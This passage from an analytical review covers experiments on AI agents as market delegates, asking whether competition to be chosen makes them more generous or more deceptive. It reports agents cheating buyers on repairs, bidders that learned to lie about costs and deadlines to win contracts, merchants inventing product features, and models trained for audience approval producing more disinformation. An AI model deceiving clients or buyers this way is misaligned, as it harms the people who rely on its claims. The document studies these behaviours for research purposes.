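GPT-5.1 buyers also overlooked the incentives that a seller's prices create. In one version, sellers had to charge for the repair they actually did. A seller that asks 5 for the small repair and 9 for the big one earns 3 on either, so it has no reason to do the wrong one. A seller that asks 4 and 7 earns 2 on the small repair and only 1 on the big one, so it gains by always doing the small one. In the single-round markets, all buyers accepted sellers whose prices averaged 4 and 7, and none accepted those whose prices averaged 5 and 9. Both groups of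 sellers intended to cheat, so the buyers were right to refuse the second group. But they accepted the first despite its clear incentive to cheat.

Buyers' attention to price also concentrated the market. Each seller that attracted any customers served about three of the four buyers on average, compared with about 1.5 among people. Sellers therefore had a strong reason to compete, but only on price.

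The sellers' instructions affected their honesty far more than reputation did. But sellers told to maximize joint earnings charged so little that they lost money on average in the markets without extra rules, and no furniture maker would keep a delegate that loses money. Fair-minded sellers did better when buyers could verify which repair they had received. When buyers could also recognize sellers, fair-minded sellers earned 1.15 per round, while self-interested sellers and those without special instructions earned about 0.86. That suggests a commercial reason to choose a fair delegate, but each market contained only one kind of seller. Fair-minded sellers also charged more, so in a mixed market, buyers that look mainly at price might have chosen cheaper rivals.

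### When buyers can see what a delegate is for

The most encouraging evidence comes from another part of Erlei's 2025 study, in which human buyers chose among sellers. The sellers were people who could hand their decisions to Claude and, in some versions, choose its instructions. Some buyers could see each AI seller's instructions, while others saw only the prices and whether a seller used AI.

Without liability or verification, buyers responded strongly to the instructions:

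| | Instructions hidden | Instructions visible |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who chose an AI told to maximize the seller's earnings | 53% | 11% |
| Buyers who chose an AI told to maximize joint earnings | 20% | 58% |
| Buyers who bought from anyone | 66% | 80% |

They did so even though the more cooperative AI charged more: 4 for the small repair and 8 for the big one, compared with the self-interested AI's 3 and 5. An honest seller at the higher prices leaves the buyer with 4 on average, because it always fixes the problem. The self-interested seller leaves the buyer with nothing on average, because it always does the small repair and charges 5.

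A cooperative delegate needs market conditions close to these. Buyers saw what each delegate was instructed to do, and most paid extra for one that would treat them well. But the experimenters guaranteed that the instructions were genuine, while a real mill would need some proof, such as the configuration binding that Hu and colleagues propose.

Sellers' earnings also depended on whether they could hide their AI's instructions. When every AI was self-interested, sellers earned an average of 1.9 each if buyers could not see this, but only 1.1 if they could. When sellers could choose their AI's instructions and buyers saw them, sellers earned 1.5. A seller might therefore prefer a selfish AI when its instructions can be hidden, and a cooperative one only once the market requires disclosure.

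AI buyers might not respond as these people did. The GPT-5.1 buyers in the later study saw prices and their own past results but never the sellers' instructions. A mill could tell its agent to weigh such information heavily, which might correct a narrow focus on price, but neither study tested that.

### Avoiding cheats and preferring the most generous

None of these experiments tests whether AI agents compete with one another on generosity. Chen's agents avoided cheats and favored a very generous candidate over a very stingy one. Those choices would discourage cheating, but they don't show that the agents would prefer the better of two good partners. Wang and colleagues' candidates differed in personality, not in how much they gave. The credence goods sellers competed on price to be chosen, but most of them continued to cheat.

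Human sellers in Erlei's experiment also didn't choose their AI's instructions to win buyers, because they didn't know that buyers might see them. The buyers' response shows that cooperative instructions could have won buyers, but not that sellers would have chosen such instructions to compete, or made them more cooperative when a rival's were cooperative too.

A direct test could start with three delegates that have all dealt honestly but differ in how soon they pay, say within 10, 20 or 30 days. If the mill's agent reliably picks the fastest payer, the experimenters could let the delegates see one another's terms and revise their own. They would also need a version, like the one in Barclay and Willer's experiment with people, in which the mill's agent sees the same records but chance decides the pairing.

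## What AI agents do to be chosen

If a mill's agent prefers customers that treat it well, furniture makers have a reason to send delegates that do. They also have a reason to send delegates that only appear to, which may be easier. Several researchers have put AI agents under pressure to be chosen, or to earn enough to survive, and recorded how the agents changed. The results depend largely on whether the agents gained from their words or their actions.

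### When choosers see only what agents write

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. Training for sales had three steps, and the other two tasks followed the same pattern:

1. The model read a product description and wrote two pitches, reasoning before each one. Its instructions told it to stay true to the description.
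2. Twenty simulated buyers with different personalities, all played by GPT-4o mini, read both pitches and each picked one. They did not see the original description.
3. The researchers trained the model to imitate the pitch that most buyers preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. In a variant called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the buyers thought of the pitches.

Simulated voters and social media users chose between campaign statements and posts in the same way. El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. They summarize the results in pairs:

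| Task | Gain from training | Reported alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behavior |

The gains are percentage points above an even split, so the sales model with the 6.3% gain won about 56.3% of its contests. Only the social media figures all come from the same trained model. In sales, the 6.3% gain came from a Llama model trained only to imitate winning pitches, and its deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing came from a Llama model trained with text feedback, which had a sales gain of 5.9%. In elections, the gain came from Llama, while the increases in harmful content came from Qwen.

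The 14.0% increase is also small in absolute terms, from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024. When GPT-4o checked the untrained model three times, the rates ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, so the increase could easily be noise. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, is much clearer. Llama's disinformation rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same training, although most other kinds of harmful content became more common in both models.

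Deception can't explain much of the gain in sales. Even if each of the three additional deceptive pitches in 1,024 had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would account for only 0.3 points of the 5.9-point gain. The rest presumably came from better writing, or from exaggeration too mild for GPT-4o to flag. People also preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou therefore show that training for approval can make a model somewhat less honest even when its instructions forbid dishonesty, but not that the model won mainly by lying. Buyers also never learned which pitches were true, so they couldn't reward honesty.

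Lying and winning were more closely linked when agents bid for contracts. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had two AI agents compete for each of 50 invented contracts. A client, played by GPT-4o, saw the bidders' statements but not the private profiles that listed their real costs and abilities. A separate auditor, also GPT-4o, compared every statement with the profiles. In one example, the client wanted a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder could meet the budget but needed 21 days, and the other could meet the deadline but charged at least $6,500, so neither could honestly promise both.

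After a bidding session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once. The table shows the results when nobody had told the agents that they could deceive or that they should be honest:

| Model | Contracts won, before and after | Turns with a false claim, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6%, 48% | 64%, 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8%, 44% | 52%, 68% |
| Grok 4 | 10%, 40% | 36%, 48% |
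| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4%, 36% | 54%, 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 2%, 32% | 44%, 56% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4%, 20% | 40%, 60% |

Every model won more and lied more after the revision. But lying alone was not enough to win, since the unrevised agents made a false claim in at least 84% of their sessions and still rarely won. Giving them explicit permission to deceive increased their false claims without clearly helping them win. The low win rates before the revision are hard to interpret because the client had to name a winner, yet the two bidders together won at most 16% of the contests in which each made a single proposal.

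As agents revised their instructions, Ying and colleagues guided some toward honesty and others toward deception. Guidance toward honesty worked well, and Gemini won every contract after receiving it. But with this guidance, Gemini and Kimi still made false claims in about 40% of their turns and averaged more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four for unguided agents. Ying and colleagues take the higher number to mean that honesty requires more rhetorical effort, but their measure counts false claims. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a truthful bidder would have done.

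Deceptive strategies transferred better to new contracts. Gemini and Qwen agents guided toward deception won all nine contracts they had not seen, while honesty-guided Qwen agents won 67%. Agents that had not revised their instructions won 11% to 22%. A deceptive bidder can promise any client whatever it asks for, but an honest bidder has to find out which of its real strengths matter to each client. In a real market, the deceptive bidder would eventually miss a deadline, and other clients might hear about it. The honesty guidance included a warning that getting caught would ruin an agent's reputation, but clients in the experiment could not catch deceptive agents or warn each other.

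Close competition seems to encourage false claims. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), AI merchants wrote listings for products from real catalogs. Each merchant saw some of its product's true features and its rivals' current listings. Merchants rarely invented features when their product differed from the others, but often did when many merchants sold nearly the same thing. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the features they added were false, despite instructions to be honest. The buyers' agents preferred a listing with invented features to an honest listing for the same product in at least 80% of comparisons.

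This is a problem for competitive altruism, because rivals also have the strongest reason to be more generous than each other when they are otherwise alike. If three furniture makers order the same oak in the same quantities, a slightly better promise about payment could decide which one gets the contract. The mill then has to know whether the furniture maker will keep the promise.

### When false claims cost sales

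Yang and colleagues next let buyers complain. Some misled buyers kept quiet, and some satisfied ones complained by mistake. The marketplace had no information about which claims were true. It lowered a merchant's rating when complaints exceeded the normal error rate, and merchants with lower ratings sold less.

To find out what changed the merchants' behavior, the researchers compared four versions:

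| Complaints lower the rating | Added text | Effect on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| No | None | Baseline |
| No | A general prompt to reflect | Almost none |
| Yes | A general prompt to reflect | Almost none |
| Yes | After a fall in rating, a note to reconsider what might have caused it | Down by 17 to 62 percentage points |

The penalty alone barely affected what the merchants wrote. They reduced their false claims only when they also got a note to watch their rating and sales and reconsider anything that might have hurt them. The largest reductions came from Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, which had made the most false claims, while GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed less. All four models are now old, and newer ones might connect a lost sale with a false claim without being prompted.

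Yang and colleagues describe the result as self-interested honesty, but the note may work partly as a hint about how to behave. They also report that a version of the note shown in every round made merchants honest even when they lost nothing by lying.

Who decides to add the note would matter more to a sawmill than the merchants' motives. A furniture maker that profits from its delegate's lies would leave the note out, but one that is losing sales because of them has a reason to add it or switch to a more honest delegate. A penalty that delegates ignore could therefore still work through their principals, as long as the principals notice why sales are falling.

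The penalty also has to spare honest delegates. When the marketplace penalized every complaint heavily, honest merchants lost 9% of their sales to mistaken complaints. They lost no sales when the marketplace ignored complaints up to the normal error rate. This allowance could let dishonest merchants lie just often enough to stay below the limit, but merchants instructed to do this lied far too often and lost their ratings.

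A mill may need to check only some buyers' promises to remove the advantage of lying. Suppose that, without checks, a false promise of fast payment raises a buyer's chance of getting the contract from one in three to 0.6. If the mill checks a share k of promises before it chooses, and rejects any buyer whose promise turns out to be false, the lying buyer's chance is 0.6 × (1 − k), which falls below one in three once k passes 44%. The mill could check less if buyers caught lying also lost other mills' business.

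### Traits that come along with the ones a market pays for

Principals select delegates too, often by how much they cost to run. Pilgrim and colleagues built a simulated market that shows how this kind of selection can change agents that never try to persuade anyone. Each of its 20 agents earned 100 units for every arithmetic answer, right or wrong. In one version, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500, so an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even. In the other, agents paid one unit for each token (a small piece of text) they wrote, so they broke even at 100 tokens per answer.

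Averaged over ten runs of each market, accuracy ended at 94% in the market that fined errors and at 10% in the one that charged only for text. Selection may not have caused all of the change, because a language model rewrote the instructions for every new agent and might have tended to make them more or less careful regardless of what the market rewarded.

Pilgrim and colleagues therefore ran a neutral condition, also ten times, in which agents earned and paid nothing. Each round, they replaced two randomly chosen agents with altered copies of other randomly chosen agents. Accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. With only ten runs, that rise could be due to chance (p = 0.12), but it suggests that rewriting alone may make instructions more thorough. Compared with the neutral condition's 67%, accuracy was 27 percentage points higher with the fines and 57 points lower with the charge for text.

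Accuracy collapsed because it depended on agents writing out their working, and the charge for text favored instructions that discouraged this, such as "You are a silent calculator". Across all the agents, those that wrote more were right more often (r = 0.82). A market can therefore change a trait it doesn't price if that trait tends to occur with one it does.

Something similar could happen to fair dealing. If furniture makers choose the delegates that close a deal in the fewest messages, they might end up with delegates that don't warn the mill when a forecast changes, even though no furniture maker wanted a dishonest delegate and no delegate planned to mislead anyone. The side effect could also help the mill. If carefully written instructions make delegates both more accurate and more honest, a market that rewards accurate forecasts might make delegates somewhat more honest without rewarding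 honesty directly.

### When earnings depend on cooperation

Selection can also make agents more cooperative. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) selected agents by their earnings in a donation game. Twelve agents played 12 rounds in pairs. One agent in each pair could give up some of its resources, and the other received twice that amount. No pair met twice, so agents couldn't return favors directly. Before giving, a donor saw how much the recipient had last given, how much the partner who received that gift had given before, and the same information one step further back.

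After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own. The researchers repeated this for ten generations and ran the whole process five times for each of three models.

Donations grew substantially in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed little lasting improvement, and GPT-4o became slightly less generous in every run. All three models are now old. The Claude runs in which donations grew substantially started with average donations of 50% to 54% of the donor's resources, while the other two started at 44% and 47%. That would fit a tipping point like the one for delegates that refuse to deal with exploiters, though five runs are too few to establish it.

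Cooperation among Claude agents grew less when donors saw only the recipient's last gift instead of a longer record, and Gemini's modest gains disappeared. The longer record let donors tell whether a recipient had given little to a generous partner or to a stingy one. In the games that Tewolde and colleagues tested, however, fuller records slightly reduced cooperation.

It is less certain that selection produced Claude's increase in generosity. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so the increase may have come partly from the way Claude rewrites strategies. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the experiment had no neutral condition to separate the two explanations. However, Vallinder and Hughes report that more generous agents tended to survive in six generations of the best Claude run, compared with two of the best GPT-4o run.

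Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested four newer models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs: two from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro), one from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and one from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 Mini). Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in response to three styles of prompt, giving 12 combinations of model and prompt. The strategies then played matches of 1,000 rounds. In a simulated population of 12, players were more likely to copy strategies that earned more, and this continued until all the players had the same attitude.

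The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over and gives the range across the 12 combinations. In the versions with errors, each player's move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

| Starting population | Aggressive share at the start | Aggressive takeovers without errors | Aggressive takeovers with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of each attitude | 33% | 2% to 27% | 14% to 40% |
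| Aggressive majority | 67% | 12% to 65% | 52% to 77% |

When the types of player started in equal numbers and there were no errors, cooperative players took over most often in ten of the 12 combinations, and neutral players narrowly led in the other two. Without errors, aggressive players never took over more often than their starting share would predict, even when they started as the majority. Errors helped aggressive players because an accidental defection can lead two cooperators to retaliate against each other for a long time. The same could happen between a mill and a buyer if a bank delayed a payment and the mill mistook the delay for cheating.

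The cooperative strategies usually earned more, as one would expect when partners meet 1,000 times and can retaliate. The models wrote each kind of strategy on request, so these results don't show that they prefer to cooperate. The gap narrowed when the models criticized and rewrote their strategies. Claude's aggressive strategies earned 61% as much as its cooperative ones before the revision and 91% afterward. Zúñiga Bolívar mentions a study by Willis and colleagues that simulated hundreds of agents and found worse outcomes with newer models. The two studies used different selection methods, and it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

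Competition between teams may also increase cooperation. Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, had six agents play repeated prisoner's dilemmas that either player could leave. Two of the three models cooperated most when agents played everyone and also belonged to one of two rival teams. This was true even in the first round, when agents didn't know who their opponent was. But six of the 15 matches were between teammates, and the instructions told agents to raise their team's score, so an agent had good reason to cooperate with an unknown opponent who might be a teammate. Nobody selected agents for being cooperative, so the experiment concerns rivalry between groups more than competition to be chosen.

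### What a direct test would have to vary

In none of these experiments did a partner compare several agents by how generously they had treated others and then pick one. Each experiment has some of the necessary parts:

| Study | Chooser picks among rivals | Chooser sees past treatment of partners | Someone checks claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Yes | No | Not for the audience |
| Ying and colleagues | Yes | No | Not for the client |
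| Yang and colleagues | Yes | Only through a rating | Indirectly, through complaints |
| Vallinder and Hughes | No | Yes | Agents make no claims |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | No | Only by the current partner | Agents make no claims |

Agents became more deceptive mostly where choosers could judge them only by what they said. They became more cooperative in some of the experiments where others could respond to what they had done. This pattern is encouraging for competitive altruism, but it is only suggestive because the experiments also differ in their models, tasks and methods of selection. Yang and colleagues' experiment comes closest to the sawmill market, but the best a merchant could do in it was to stop lying. It could not win buyers from an honest rival by treating them even better.

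*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a simulated market that researchers could adapt for a direct test. Buyers see each seller's reputation, price and advertised quality, and any warrant on the product, but learn the true quality only after paying. Buyers and sellers both remember earlier rounds, and researchers can change one rule at a time.

A sawmill version could have three delegates promise the mill a payment date and later decide when to pay. Paying early would reduce the principal's earnings by a known amount. The delegates would also get chances to invent quality complaints that the mill could never detect. The experimenters would then vary three things independently, which gives eight versions of the market:

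- Visibility: the mill sees either nothing about a delegate's past or the dates on which it paid other mills.
- Choice among rivals: either the mill picks one of the three delegates or chance assigns one.
- Checking: the mill either has to take promises on trust or learns before choosing whether each delegate can keep its promise, for instance because the money is already set aside.

Suppose the mill can see payment records. If delegates pay earlier when the mill chooses among them than when chance decides, they are competing to be chosen. Barclay and Willer's experiment made the same kind of comparison with people. If the records improve payment even when chance decides, that improvement is a response to being watched.

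Comparing promises made with and without checks would show how much of the competition consists of empty promises. If delegates promise payment within ten days when nobody checks, but only within 25 days when somebody does, most of their apparent generosity is false. The experimenters would also have to record the actual payment dates, because a study that measured only promises would rate the delegate that lied most as the most generous.

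The hidden complaints matter most for judging whether delegates have become more cooperative or only better at appearing so. If a delegate pays earlier and stops inventing complaints, it treats the mill better overall, but if it pays earlier and invents more, it may be recovering its money in a way the mill can't see. The mill could still gain on balance, so the experimenters should add up all its gains and losses.

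A longer version could let furniture makers replace their delegates after each season, based on profit. It would need a neutral condition in which they replace delegates at random, and many separate markets, because the agents within one market copy and influence one another. In the arithmetic experiment's neutral condition, accuracy rose by 29 points, and ten runs were too few to tell whether that rise was real. The effect of competition on generosity could well be smaller.
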